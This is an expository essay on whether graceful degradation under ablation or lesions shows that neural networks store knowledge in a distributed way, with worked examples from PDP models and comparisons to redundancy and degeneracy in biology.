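# Graceful degradation, ablation robustness and self-repair as evidence of distributed storage

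## How removing parts is used to infer where knowledge is stored

A neural network is a system of many simple, connected units. Brains are neural networks, and so, in a much simplified form, are the artificial networks of cognitive science and machine learning. One old way to find out how such a system works is to disable part of it and see what changes. This is called ablation when done to an artificial network, while damage to part of a brain is called a lesion. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, borrowed the term "ablation" from biology for a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. For the method to be useful, the system must keep working at least somewhat with a part missing, because if every removal stops everything, the removals reveal little about what each part does.

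When a network is damaged, its performance may decline slowly as the damage grows (graceful degradation), hold steady because other parts make up for the missing one, or collapse. In 1986 the parallel distributed processing (PDP) group, led by David Rumelhart and James McClelland, took slow decline as a sign that knowledge in a network is spread over many connections and has no separate location. This inference is weaker than it looks, because several quite different ways of storing knowledge produce the same slow decline.

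### Weights and activations

In the models that McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton describe in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), each unit does very little. It receives excitatory and inhibitory signals from other units and sends out signals in turn. A unit's activation is a number that says how active it is at a given moment. Each connection has a weight, which is a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. In the simplest case, the sum of the weighted signals a unit receives sets its activation.

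In *Connectionism and the Mind*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002) work through a network that McClelland designed in 1981 to hold facts about 27 members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. It has 68 units: one for each person, one for each name, and 14 for properties such as age group, education and occupation. Activating the unit for the name "Art" sends a signal to Art's person unit and on to the units for Jet, forties, junior high school, single and pusher. During this process, the activations vary between −0.20 and 1.00 while the weights stay fixed.

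A network's knowledge could refer to either its pattern of activity or its weights. The pattern is temporary, but the weights persist and make it possible to produce the pattern again. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart write in *Distributed Representations* (1986) that patterns which are not active "do not exist anywhere". The network stores only the connection strengths that can re-create them.

*An overview of parallel distributed processing* (Heyl, 1995) gives a numerical example of a network that associates the look of an object with its smell. The sight of the object sets four input units to +1, −1, −1 and +1, and one of the output units should then have an activation of −1. Weights of −0.25, +0.25, +0.25 and −0.25 produce this activation, since each of the four products is −0.25 and they add up to −1. When the object is taken away, the activations vanish and the association remains only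 in the four weights.

### Local, extended and superposed storage

Suppose the same output unit should produce −1 for object A and +1 for objects B and C. The weights can do this in at least three ways.

With local storage, each object has an input unit and a weight that serve nothing else. The Jets and Sharks network is local in this sense, with its one unit per person. With extended storage, each object uses several units, say four, and in the simplest version no two objects share any, so that the network needs twelve weights. With superposed storage, all three objects use the same four input units and differ only in the pattern. Let A be +1, −1, −1, +1, as in Heyl's example; let B be −1, +1, −1, +1; and let C be +1 on all four. Work out the four weights that each object would need if it were alone, add the three sets together, and the result is −0.25, +0.75, +0.25, +0.25. These four numbers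 give the right output for every object, and none of them belongs to A, B or C. (The sums come out exactly because the three patterns are uncorrelated. Similar patterns would interfere with each other under so simple a scheme.)

| Storage | Number of weights | Outputs for A, B, C when intact | Outputs after the loss of the first weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 3 | −1, +1, +1 | 0, +1, +1 |
| Extended, not shared | 12 | −1, +1, +1 | −0.75, +1, +1 |
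| Superposed | 4 | −1, +1, +1 | −0.75, +0.75, +1.25 |

The removal erases A completely if storage is local, and weakens A by the same amount in each of the other two arrangements. Those two differ in the effect on B and C, which change only when the objects share weights.

People have used "distributed" to mean both extended representation, in which many units represent one item, and superposition, in which the same units or weights represent several items. According to *Distributed Representation* (1989), a University of Pittsburgh dissertation, researchers characterized the idea in diverse ways and nobody had yet given a general account of it. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* follows the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who argued in 1991 that superposition is the sense worth keeping. It also notes that resistance to damage comes from extended representation. If many units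 represent an item, losing one is not catastrophic, whether or not those units also represent other items. Superposition comes in degrees, since one weight may serve three items or three hundred, and some items in a network may share more weights than others.

It is also hard to tell local from distributed storage by looking at activity. Retrieving Art in the Jets and Sharks network activates many units, as it would in a distributed network. Hinton and colleagues concede that the line between the two "almost completely disappears" in some models. The main difference they see is that a local system has a particular unit that works as a handle for the item. Removing parts looks like a good way to test for such a unit.

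### Where a function sits

Which part of a network does which job is a separate question from how the network stores items. The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson set out the usual vocabulary for discussing this division of labor in their book *Discovering Complexity* (1993). In *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997), Bechtel summarizes how he and Richardson think research tends to proceed.

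Researchers often start with simple, or direct, localization, which assigns a whole ability to one component. Paul Broca did this in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. Complex localization divides the ability into smaller tasks and finds a component for each. In the standard example, from 1874, Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and placed them in different areas. Models at this stage assume that processing runs forward from one component to the next. When researchers then discover feedback, they arrive at what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system. Bechtel's example is the macaque visual system as Daniel Felleman and David van Essen mapped it in 1991. Their map has 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all that are possible, and most run in both directions.

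Bechtel insists that even in an integrated system, the parts have their own tasks. Some areas process colour, others shape or movement. His notion of integration is therefore weaker than the name suggests. In a more strongly integrated system, the parts depend on each other so heavily that nobody can assign them separate functions. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, describes this scale of integration using Herbert Simon's term "nearly decomposable". A system is nearly decomposable when interactions within its subsystems do more to determine the properties of the components than interactions between subsystems do. The more integrated the parts are, the less decomposable the system is. Removing one part at a time doesn't reliably show how integrated they are, so tests of integration compare the loss of two parts together with the loss of each alone.

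Storage can be distributed even if a brain or an artificial network has a distinct module for a certain kind of content, because each item can be spread over the whole module. Hinton and colleagues call their representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". In one of their examples, mental images and sentence structures have separate modules, and different images are different patterns over the same units. In another, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. One group of units represents whoever does the liking, and a second group represents whatever they like. Either group can represent any animal or food as a pattern over its units, so no units are reserved for chimpanzees.

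Localization requires less than its critics sometimes suppose. Ylikoski points out that a localized function need not occupy one continuous region, and that the region may serve other functions too. The same system can therefore produce very different damage patterns. Removing the whole module for sentence structure eliminates one ability and spares the rest, while destroying a few units at a time inside the module may weaken that ability gradually.

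### The argument from damage

Heyl states the argument in the form in which it usually circulates. Part of the evidence for distributed storage, he writes, comes from how performance declines after brain damage, and he connects this with Karl Lashley's work of 1929, in which the removal of brain tissue led to a gradual loss and did not delete one concept or one motor function. Set out in premises, the reasoning goes like this:

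1. As the system loses components, its performance degrades gracefully.
2. Superposed storage predicts graceful degradation.
3. Local storage does not predict it.
4. So the system's storage is probably superposed.

As a deduction this fails, because premise 2 leads from the kind of storage to the damage pattern and the conclusion goes the other way. That is no great objection. Plenty of sound empirical reasoning has this form, and the word "probably" allows for it. What counts is how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than its rival does. A damage pattern E favours a hypothesis S over a rival R only so far as P(E given S), the probability of seeing E if S is true, exceeds P(E given R). In terms of odds:

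P(S given E) / P(R given E) = [P(E given S) / P(E given R)] × [P(S) / P(R)]

If, for illustration, graceful degradation has a probability of 0.9 under superposed storage and 0.1 under local storage, then observing it multiplies the odds of superposed over local storage by nine. But extended storage without sharing also predicts a slow decline. If graceful degradation has a probability of 0.9 under that hypothesis too, its likelihood ratio with superposed storage is 1, so the observation does not favour either. The same is true of a network that holds spare copies. Even if Premise 3 is true, the argument shows at most that storage is not local.

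Premise 3 is not always true either. Suppose an experimenter destroys the person units of the Jets and Sharks network one at a time and, after each loss, tests how many of the 27 people the network can still describe from their names. Each loss wipes out one person completely, but the average score falls in a straight line, by one twenty-seventh each time, which looks like graceful degradation on a graph. To tell local from distributed storage, the experimenter has to test each item separately and see whether it weakens gradually or disappears all at once.

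The last term of the formula, P(S) / P(R), represents the reasons to believe in superposition before any lesion experiments. The PDP group had some, including an argument from efficiency that doesn't depend on lesions. Hinton and colleagues show that a network can often encode a feature more accurately with broadly tuned units than with narrow ones, as long as few features are present at once. If each of n units responds to a zone of radius r in a space of k dimensions, the accuracy is proportional to n × r^(k−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate.

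The likelihood rule also applies to the opposite inference, long used by neuropsychologists, that the loss of one ability shows that the ability was stored locally. Martha Farah objected in 1994 that PDP networks can produce such selective losses too, and built three that did. In response, LibreTexts cites an experiment by David Medler, Michael Dawson and Alan Kingstone (2005), who trained a network on a logic problem, worked out what each of its 16 hidden units (the units between input and output) responded to, and then removed them one at a time. Removing more local units caused more severe and specific deficits. Farah had assumed that her networks stored everything in a distributed way, which they argue nobody can assume without looking inside. The experiment concerns one small network, but it still seems right to me that a selective deficit counts against distributed storage only if distributed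 storage makes that deficit unlikely.

### Five questions to ask of a damage experiment

Two experimenters can both report that a network is "robust to ablation" after doing quite different things to it. They may differ in what they removed, how they chose it, what they put in its place, what they measured, and whether they retrained the network afterwards. Each of these choices can change the result, as the small superposed network with the weights −0.25, +0.75, +0.25 and +0.25 shows.

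An experimenter may remove a weight, a unit, a layer or a whole module. Storage can be local at one scale and distributed at another, so a result at one scale does not carry over to the others.

Researchers may remove parts at random, or start with the least important or the most important. Removing the first weight gives outputs of −0.75, +0.75 and +1.25 for A, B and C. Removing the second, which is the largest, gives −0.25, +0.25 and +0.25. A network that still works after losing its least important weights may only have had some unused ones.

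The result of ablating a unit also depends on what value replaces its activation. Experimenters commonly use zero, but they can also use the unit's average activation over many inputs or its activation for some other input. When the network is shown object A, replacing the second input unit's activation with zero gives an output of −0.25. Using the unit's average over the three objects, which is one third, gives 0. Using its value for object B gives +0.5, which is the wrong answer.

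The apparent damage also depends on how it is measured. After the second weight is removed, every output keeps the correct sign but loses three quarters of its size, so a test that scores only the sign detects no damage. Averages over items hide damage in the same way, as the Jets and Sharks case shows.

Finally, retraining can fully reverse the effect of the damage. The delta rule, a common learning procedure, changes each weight in proportion to the output error multiplied by the input unit's activation. If the second weight is lost, repeatedly applying the rule to the other three brings them to −1, +1 and +1, which again give the right output for A, B and C. A score taken after retraining therefore measures what the surviving weights could learn, which may be far more than they held right after the damage.

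## Graceful degradation and why superposed storage produces it

McClelland and colleagues apply the phrase "graceful degradation" to two different networks. The Jets and Sharks network degrades gracefully, on their account, because a faulty description still retrieves the right person, unless the fault makes the description fit somebody else better. The other, a pattern associator, turns one pattern of activation into another. Its retrieval degrades gracefully both when the input is poor and when the network loses whole units or random sets of connections. In a companion chapter, Hinton and colleagues describe how, when their word-reading network loses a unit, several words typically become slightly less reliable rather than one word disappearing.

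The term therefore covers tolerance of bad input, tolerance of damage, and loss shared among items. A network can have one of these properties without the others.

All of these claims are about models, and the inference from models to the human mind is weaker. Hinton and colleagues think the best psychological evidence for distributed representations is how closely their strengths and weaknesses match those of people. Gradual decline under damage is one point of comparison.

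### The rose and the steak

The pattern associator of McClelland and colleagues has four input units for the sight of an object and four output units for its smell, with no units in between. The sight of a rose is coded as +1, −1, −1, +1 and its smell as −1, −1, +1, +1. The sight of a steak is coded as −1, +1, −1, +1 and its smell as −1, +1, +1, −1.

To store a pair, the modeller makes each weight proportional to the product of the activations of the two units it links. This is a version of the Hebb rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Here each weight is a quarter of the product, so that four inputs produce an output of full size. As with objects A, B and C, adding the sets of weights stores both pairs in the same connections. Each cell below lists the weights from input units 1 to 4.

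| Output unit | Rose alone | Steak alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 | +0.25, −0.25, +0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0, +0.5, −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, +0.25, −0.25, +0.25 | −0.5, +0.5, 0, 0 |
| 3 | +0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.25 | −0.25, +0.25, −0.25, +0.25 | 0, 0, −0.5, +0.5 |
| 4 | +0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.25 | +0.25, −0.25, +0.25, −0.25 | +0.5, −0.5, 0, 0 |

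The summed weights reproduce both smells exactly. For example, output unit 2 has only two nonzero weights after the sum, and they give −1 for the rose and +1 for the steak. Such weights can be learned instead of set by hand. In Kutztown University's *PDP Pattern Associator Model to Illustrate Learning and Graceful Degradation*, students start the rose pair from random weights and apply small corrections until the network produces the right smell.

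Suppose the third element of the rose's sight is missing, so that the input is +1, −1, 0, +1. With the weights for the rose alone, every output keeps its sign and shrinks to three quarters of its size. With the summed weights, the outputs are −0.5, −1, +0.5 and +1. The signs are still right, but two outputs have halved and the other two are unchanged. Adding the steak also leaves less margin for error. If the third element has the wrong sign instead of being missing, the rose-only weights still give every output the right sign at half strength, but the summed weights give zero at output units 1 and 3.

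Removing the third input unit has the same effect as feeding it a zero, because the product of a weight and an activation is zero if either one is zero. A network that tolerates this kind of bad input therefore tolerates the corresponding damage equally well.

The damage from cutting a single connection depends on which one is cut. Cutting the connection from input unit 3 to output unit 1 weakens that output from −1 to −0.5 for both the rose and the steak, and cutting the connection from input unit 4 as well reduces it to zero. Eight of the sixteen summed weights are already zero, because the rose and steak weights there were opposite and cancelled, so cutting one connection at random has an even chance of doing no damage.

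### Fifty patterns over a thousand connections

Four input units are too few to show a trend, because with the summed weights an output unit can lose only none, half or all of its signal. Hinton and colleagues explain why larger networks do better with what they call a "conspiracy effect". A network can store a new item without wiping out the old ones if it changes very many weights very slightly. For the new item, these changes all push in the same direction and add up. For an unrelated item, some push the right way and some the wrong way, so they mostly cancel. A short calculation shows how far this effect protects a network.

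Let one output unit receive connections from N input units, and let the network store P pairs of patterns in which every element is +1 or −1 at random. Write x(j, m) for the value of input unit j in item m, and y(m) for the correct output. The Hebb rule then gives the connection from input unit j the weight

w(j) = y(1)x(j, 1) + y(2)x(j, 2) + … + y(P)x(j, P)

(Dividing by N, as in the rose example, would change the size of the output but not its sign.)

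When the network receives the input for item 1, we multiply each connection's contribution by the correct output y(1), so that a positive total means the output has the correct sign. An intact connection then contributes 1 + R. The 1 comes from item 1's own trace, and R is the sum of the other P − 1 traces, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. So R has mean zero and variance P − 1.

Next, delete each connection with probability p. A deleted connection contributes nothing, so the average contribution falls to 1 − p. The average squared contribution is (1 − p)P, because the mean square of 1 + R is 1 + (P − 1). Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance of one contribution:

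(1 − p)P − (1 − p)² = (1 − p)(P − 1 + p)

Adding up N independent contributions multiplies both the mean and the variance by N. The signal-to-noise ratio at the output unit, meaning the mean divided by the standard deviation, is therefore

N(1 − p) / √[N(1 − p)(P − 1 + p)] = √[N(1 − p) / (P − 1 + p)]

When N is large, the total is close to normally distributed, so the ratio determines how often the output has the wrong sign. The table gives the results for 1,000 input units and 50 stored pairs. The last column shows how often all the outputs would be right at once if the network had 1,000 output units with independent errors.

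| Connections deleted | Signal-to-noise ratio | Outputs with the wrong sign | Patterns with every output right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 0.0003% | 99.7% |
| 25% | 3.9 | 0.005% | 95% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 0.07% | 48% |
| 75% | 2.2 | 1.2% | almost none |
| 90% | 1.4 | 8% | almost none |

With half its connections gone, the network still gets more than 999 signs in 1,000 right. One reason is that the ratio scales with the square root of the fraction of connections left, so losing half of them lowers it by only 30%. Whether the decline counts as graceful depends on the score. The share of single outputs that are correct hardly changes until most of the connections are missing, but the share of patterns recalled perfectly falls from 95% to almost nothing as the damage grows from a quarter of the connections to three quarters.

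The formula also shows that the network withstands damage because it has spare capacity, which storing more items uses up. An intact network that stores P/(1 − p) items has the same signal-to-noise ratio as a network that stores P items and has lost a fraction p of its connections. Cutting half the connections of the network with 50 items therefore gives the same error rate as storing 100 items in the undamaged network, and cutting nine tenths gives the same error rate as storing 500. With 200 items on the same 1,000 connections, 1.2% of the signs are wrong before any damage, and 5.7% after the loss of half the connections.

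*Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) describes each memory trace as spread over many connections, and each connection as taking part in many traces. Spreading a trace makes it robust, but sharing its connections with other traces adds noise. A trace would survive damage better still if it had a thousand connections that no other trace used. McClelland and Rumelhart also imagine a complete memory system as having hundreds or thousands of "partially redundant" modules. If such a system declined slowly, the redundant modules could be responsible as easily as the superposed weights inside them.

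Superposition spreads the loss over all the items. In the network with 50 items, a typical connection pushes the output the right way for about 28 of them and the wrong way for the other 22. Cutting that connection weakens the output slightly for the 28 and improves it slightly for the 22. It takes many such cuts to change the sign of any single item's output, and by then the outputs for the other items have weakened about as much.

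The items lose accuracy equally only because all the items in this calculation are stored with equal strength and none resembles another. Suppose the network stores one of the 50 items at double strength, as it might after extra training. When 90% of the connections are gone, about 0.3% of that item's signs are wrong, compared with 8.5% for each of the others.

Networks that learn from examples behave similarly. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes a network that learned to convert spelling to sound. Further training on "dint" improved its performance on "tint". Further training on "pint", where the same letters need a different vowel, made its performance on "tint" worse, and training on "comb" hardly affected it. Words that follow a common pattern reinforce each other's weights, so the network learns them sooner and loses them only after more damage. The fact that some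 words survive a lesion better than others therefore does not by itself show that they are stored separately.

### A superposed store that fails at one cut

The calculation also assumes that the output unit simply adds up its inputs. A different rule can make the same kind of storage brittle, as an example from Hinton and colleagues shows. They wanted to connect the spelling of words with their meanings, a task that seems to call for local storage. A short word's spelling gives almost no clue to its meaning, so there is little regularity for shared weights to capture, and one unit per word would be enough.

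Their alternative has three layers. The bottom layer represents letters in particular positions (graphemes). The top layer represents features of meaning, which they call sememes. Each unit in the middle layer responds to a set of words and sends a signal to the unit for every feature that belongs to any word in the set. A feature unit becomes active only if all the active middle units send it a signal.

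The correct features always pass this test, but a wrong one may pass by accident. If u middle units are active, each responds to w words, and a fraction q of all meanings contain the feature, the probability of such an accident is

[1 − (1 − q)^(w − 1)]^u

For ten active units, 20 words per unit and a feature found in 1% of meanings, this probability is about 2.5 in 100 million. Sharing the middle units causes almost no errors as long as each feature is rare.

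But if someone cuts one connection between an active middle unit and a correct feature, that feature receives nine signals where it needs ten, and wrongly stays off. Losing the entire middle unit does less harm, because the threshold falls with the number of active units, from ten to nine, and the correct features still reach it.

Hinton and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to lower the threshold and add middle units to compensate for the extra wrong features this lets in. In the example, a threshold of nine signals out of ten raises the probability of a wrong feature to only about 1.2 in a million. The second is to have middle units suppress all features that do not belong to any of their words. A wrong feature then usually receives several suppressing signals, so the network can do without one of them. Either change makes the network degrade more gracefully while each middle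 unit still serves many words.

### Twenty words and one missing unit

Hinton and colleagues then trained a network of this general kind, with 30 grapheme units, 20 middle units and 30 meaning units. They used 20 three-letter words, with ten grapheme units for each letter position. They gave each word a meaning by including each of the 30 features with a probability of 0.2, so a word had about six features on average. The meaning units were also connected to each other, and the network settled into an answer over many small steps, each partly random. After long training, it produced exactly the right meaning 99.9% of the time.

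They then removed one middle unit and tested the network again. With a unit missing, the network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, while the intact network would have made about ten. Removing any one middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words.

A local network with 20 middle units could give each of the 20 words its own unit. Removing one unit would then lose one word completely. If the tests covered the words equally, this would cause around 500 errors in 10,000 tests, all on the same word. The distributed network made fewer than a third as many errors, and they were spread across different words.

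This is good evidence of shared loss. It is weaker evidence of gradual decline, because removing one unit out of 20 gives a single point on the curve. (Hinton and colleagues also damaged the network more heavily, by adding noise to its connections, but they did so to study retraining.)

Some wrong answers had one or two features too many or too few, as one would expect from a weakened signal, but 83 of the 140 errors were exactly the meaning of another word. Thirty features allow more than a billion patterns, and only 19 of those belonged to the other words, so random errors would almost never have matched one.

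The connections between the meaning units explain these errors. Training made the 20 meanings into stable patterns, and activity close to one of them tends to settle into it. Hinton and colleagues call this a "clean-up" effect. It usually corrects a faulty signal from the middle layer, but when the loss of a unit brings the signal closer to the wrong meaning, the activity settles into that meaning instead.

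Damage to the rose associator weakens its outputs, while a damaged word network often still gives a complete answer but is wrong more often. The word network's average performance over many tests can decline gradually even though a typical single answer is either entirely right or a different word.

### The comparison with deep dyslexia

Some people with brain damage make errors like these. In deep dyslexia, a person may read the word PEACH aloud as APRICOT. This is puzzling if each word has one entry in memory, which a reader either finds or does not. To come so close in meaning, the reader must apparently have found the entry for PEACH, but then it is hard to see why they do not say "peach", since they may well be able to say it.

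Hinton and colleagues avoid the puzzle by dropping the idea of a single entry. In their account, the printed word PEACH gives the meaning units approximately the right input. Interactions among those units then complete the pattern for APRICOT, without the reader first finding PEACH and then losing it.

The errors also vary between sessions. Rossen describes how a person with deep dyslexia might read BEAR correctly in one session, as LION in another and as PEAR in a third. Two people can respond differently to the same word and still have similar overall rates of semantic and visual errors. The correct readings are evidence that the damage has not erased the word. This pattern fits a network in which damage makes the reading of each word less reliable, but unreliable access to an intact local entry would produce the same pattern.

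The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence for superposed storage. The simulated meanings were random sets of features, so any two were similar only by chance, unlike the meanings of "peach" and "apricot". More importantly, the whole-word errors come from the clean-up among the meaning units, which a network with local word units could also have. If damage cut some of the connections from a single PEACH unit to its features, the meaning units might well settle into the pattern for APRICOT. Semantic errors are therefore better evidence for interacting features of meaning than for shared units in the layer below.

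### Wood's lesion experiments

Hinton and colleagues mention that similar effects had appeared in other distributed models, citing a 1978 study by C. C. Wood. Wood revisited Lashley's experiments on brains by making lesions in a network that James Anderson and colleagues had designed.

Bullinaria cites Wood's study as one of a few early simulations that seemed to show a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A much more than task B and another lesion does the reverse. Neuropsychologists often take this pattern as a sign that the two tasks depend on separate modules. Bullinaria attributes the effect largely to the small size of the early networks, where individual neurons acted as modules.

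Such a pattern is easy to produce in the four-weight network that stores objects A, B and C in the weights −0.25, +0.75, +0.25 and +0.25. Cutting the second and third weights reduces the output for A to zero and halves the output for B. Cutting the second and fourth reduces the output for B to zero and halves the output for A. All four weights serve both objects, although the damage alone would suggest that A and B are stored separately.

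In a network with a thousand connections instead of four, random lesions rarely do this. Each cut helps some items and harms others, but over hundreds of cuts these differences largely average out, so items of equal strength decline together. Superposition therefore reliably produces shared loss only in a network that is large compared with the number of items and the size of the lesion. The word network has 20 middle units, so it is not especially large either.

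### What the Jets and Sharks network tolerates

The Jets and Sharks network stores information locally, so it is a good test of which kinds of graceful degradation require superposed storage. Tolerance of bad input clearly doesn't require it.

Ken, for instance, is a Shark in his twenties who finished high school, is single and works as a burglar. If a description wrongly gives his education as junior high school but is otherwise correct, Ken's unit still matches four of the five properties, and nobody else's matches more than three. If the only mistake is "pusher" in place of "burglar", Ken still matches four properties, but so do Nick and Fred. McClelland and colleagues therefore qualify their claim, saying that errors in the description do no fatal harm until they make it fit another person at least as well. Retrieval tolerates errors in this way because the person units compete and the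 best match wins, regardless of how the network stores the people.

The network tolerates some damage. McClelland and colleagues simulated a model that lacked the information that Lance was a burglar. When they retrieved Lance, his other properties partly activated the units of similar people, who were all burglars, so the network filled in the right occupation.

The method works for Lance because he is typical, and would probably fail for Ralph. Ralph is a pusher, but Mike, the only other person with the same gang, age, education and marital status, is a bookie. The network can replace a missing connection only where the facts follow a pattern. Someone who saw only Lance's case could easily mistake the recovery for evidence of distributed storage.

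Shared loss separates the two kinds of storage better, but only if the experimenter removes the right units. Removing a person unit erases only that person, but removing the "burglar" unit takes one property away from nine people and erases nobody. That looks much like the result from the word network, even though this network has a separate unit for each person. To rule out units dedicated to a single item, an experimenter has to remove every candidate in turn, as Hinton and colleagues could do with the 20 middle units of their word network.

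## Redundancy, degeneracy and other ways to survive damage

The Jets and Sharks network has one unit per person, but a local store can give each item several units of its own. These spare copies are a stronger objection to premise 3 of the argument from damage (that local storage does not predict graceful degradation).

### Ten copies of each item

Suppose a network has ten units for each item, and any one of them is enough to retrieve it. If damage destroys each unit independently with probability p, the item is lost with probability p^10. For p = 0.5 that is 1 in 1,024, so when half the units are destroyed, the network loses about 0.1% of its items. With c copies of each item, the expected fraction of items lost is p^c, so at p = 0.5 twenty copies would reduce it to about one in a million.

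*A Network Model for the Correlation between Epistasis and Genomic Complexity*, a study of simulated gene networks, treats duplicate genes the same way, counting a mutation as silent as long as one intact copy remains.

On average, such a store performs much like a superposed one. Suppose the network holds 50 items with 1,000 outputs each and produces random outputs when an item is missing, so that half of that item's outputs are wrong. After losing 50%, 75% and 90% of its units, it gets 0.05%, 2.8% and 17% of all outputs wrong. The pattern associator gets 0.07%, 1.2% and 8% wrong after losing the same percentages of its connections. Both networks tolerate heavy damage and then get worse quickly. They are also the same size, ignoring any wiring the copies need in order to compete. The first has 500 units with 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing connections each, and the second has 1,000 input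 units wired to 1,000 output units, so each has a million connections.

The scores of individual items differ between the two stores, however. At 75% damage, each pattern in the superposed store has about 12 wrong outputs out of 1,000, and nearly all have between 5 and 20. In the store with copies, about three of the 50 items are gone and the rest are perfect. The distribution of loss over items is therefore the better evidence, as it was for the Jets and Sharks network.

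Finding that every item gets slightly worse is still not conclusive evidence of superposed storage, because the result depends on what the experimenter removes. Suppose they cut half the connections in a purely local store at random instead of destroying whole units. The copies still recognise their pattern easily with 500 of their 1,000 inputs. Each output of each item depends on ten connections, one from each copy, so about 0.1% of those outputs lose all their connections. These gaps are scattered evenly over all 50 items, so every item gets slightly worse and none vanishes, just as in a superposed store.

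Mike Page, in a "localist manifesto" of 2000, and Jeffrey Bowers, in a 2009 paper that relied largely on recordings from single neurons, defended models in which a unit can stand for one word, object or person. The obvious answer to the complaint that such models are fragile is to add spare units. A model with spare units is still localist under the definition that LibreTexts takes from Bowers, in which a distributed code has no unit devoted to a given word or person. In the store with ten copies, every unit is devoted to one item, but no unit is indispensable. Random damage mostly reveals whether units are indispensable, whereas localist and distributed models differ in whether units are devoted to single items.

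### Two engines, or sails and oars

Identical copies are one way to survive the loss of a part, though probably not the most common one in living things. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, compares a boat with two engines to a boat with sails and oars. The first has redundancy because its engines do the same job in the same way, while the second has degeneracy. *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (Edelman and Gally, 2001) defines degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. One of its standard examples is the genetic code, in which several three-letter sequences can specify the same amino acid.

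The difference between redundancy and degeneracy matters when conditions change. Dirty fuel stops both of a ship's engines, but a ship with sails and oars can still be rowed when there is no wind. The definition of degeneracy in *Networked buffering* requires components to respond alike under some conditions and differently under others. An experimenter who tests under only one condition therefore can't tell degenerate parts from redundant ones.

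Nervous systems have both redundancy and degeneracy. Whitacre's *Degeneracy* (2010) cites the pacemaker neurons of jellyfish as an example of redundancy, since many of them generate the same swimming rhythm. For degeneracy, *Brain's Best Kept Secret* cites Eve Marder's work on the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of activity in a small circuit of neurons. Two simulated circuits with quite different ion channels and synapses fire in the same pattern, and recordings show that real animals also vary in structure while keeping the rhythm. This degeneracy is between whole circuits, so it means that evolution or development can reach the same rhythm by different routes, not that either circuit could lose a neuron and keep producing the rhythm.

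Sometimes a system survives damage even though nothing replaces the missing part. The biologist Andreas Wagner uses the term "distributed robustness" for cases in which many different parts contribute to a function, without back-up copies. Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, mention metabolic feedback, where the end product of a chain of reactions inhibits the enzyme at the start of the chain.

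Feedback inhibition can reduce the effect of losing an enzyme. Let a be the amount of the first enzyme in a pathway and x the amount of end product, which the cell uses up at a rate equal to x. Without feedback, the enzyme makes product at rate a, so x settles at a, and losing half the enzyme halves the product. If the product inhibits the enzyme so that the rate is a/x, then x settles where a/x = x, at the square root of a. Losing half the enzyme now lowers the product by only about 29%. The remaining enzyme works faster because there is less product to inhibit it, so this compensation doesn't require another enzyme.

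Writers do not always distinguish degeneracy from distributed robustness. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, list distributed robustness as another name for degeneracy. One of Félix and Wagner's examples fits both terms, since a cell may make an important metabolite by a second pathway that shares no enzyme with the blocked one. The feedback example fits only distributed robustness, because it has no second pathway.

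### When a removal has no effect

In all these arrangements, a single ablation can look harmless even when the part removed had a function. Félix and Wagner describe a clear example in the worm *C. elegans*. The worm's egg-laying organ, the vulva, develops from three cells in a row of six. A chemical signal induces the cells to form it, and several genes inhibit this signaling. Disabling only the gene for GAP-1 or only the gene for SLI-1 leaves the organ normal, but disabling both makes too many cells develop into vulva. SLI-1 helps break down the receptor for the signal, while GAP-1 inhibits a protein further along the pathway, so the two genes are not copies of each other.

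*Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks* reports that about 80% of yeast genes can be deleted, one at a time, without affecting survival or growth rate in several environments. It attributes only a small part of this robustness to duplicate genes and most of it to unrelated genes. Wagner likewise judges distributed robustness at least as important as gene redundancy, although *Mutational Robustness of Gene Regulatory Networks* notes that other researchers have challenged this ranking.

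Researchers also exposed yeast to a very wide range of chemicals and stresses, and found that nearly every gene mattered for optimal growth in at least one of these conditions. Similarly, if a neural network keeps its score after losing a unit, the unit may be redundant, or the test may not require what the unit does.

Can one measure redundancy and degeneracy without removing anything? Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, proposed a way. They vary the activity of a group of parts at random and calculate how much the output reveals about that variation, a quantity called mutual information. Write I(k) for its average over all groups of k parts, in a system of n parts. Then

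redundancy = n × I(1) − I(n)

degeneracy = the sum of I(k) − (k/n) × I(n), for k from 1 to n

Take a system of four parts, and choose the unit of measurement so that a single part always has I(1) = 1.

| How the parts affect the output | I(1), I(2), I(3), I(4) | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each in its own way | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All in the same way | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Overlapping, so that any two have the full effect | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |

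The system made of pure copies has the most redundancy, but the one whose parts overlap without being copies has the most degeneracy. This matches the verbal definitions well.

The degeneracy measure can mislead, as Kocaoglu and Alexander found when they applied it to random networks of ten on-off nodes. Cutting connections raised the measured degeneracy, even though a network with fewer connections has fewer ways to reach the same output. They attributed this to isolated nodes freezing, since an output that never changes looks like one that nothing can disturb. When they gave every node a small chance of flipping at random, cutting more connections lowered the measured degeneracy, as expected.

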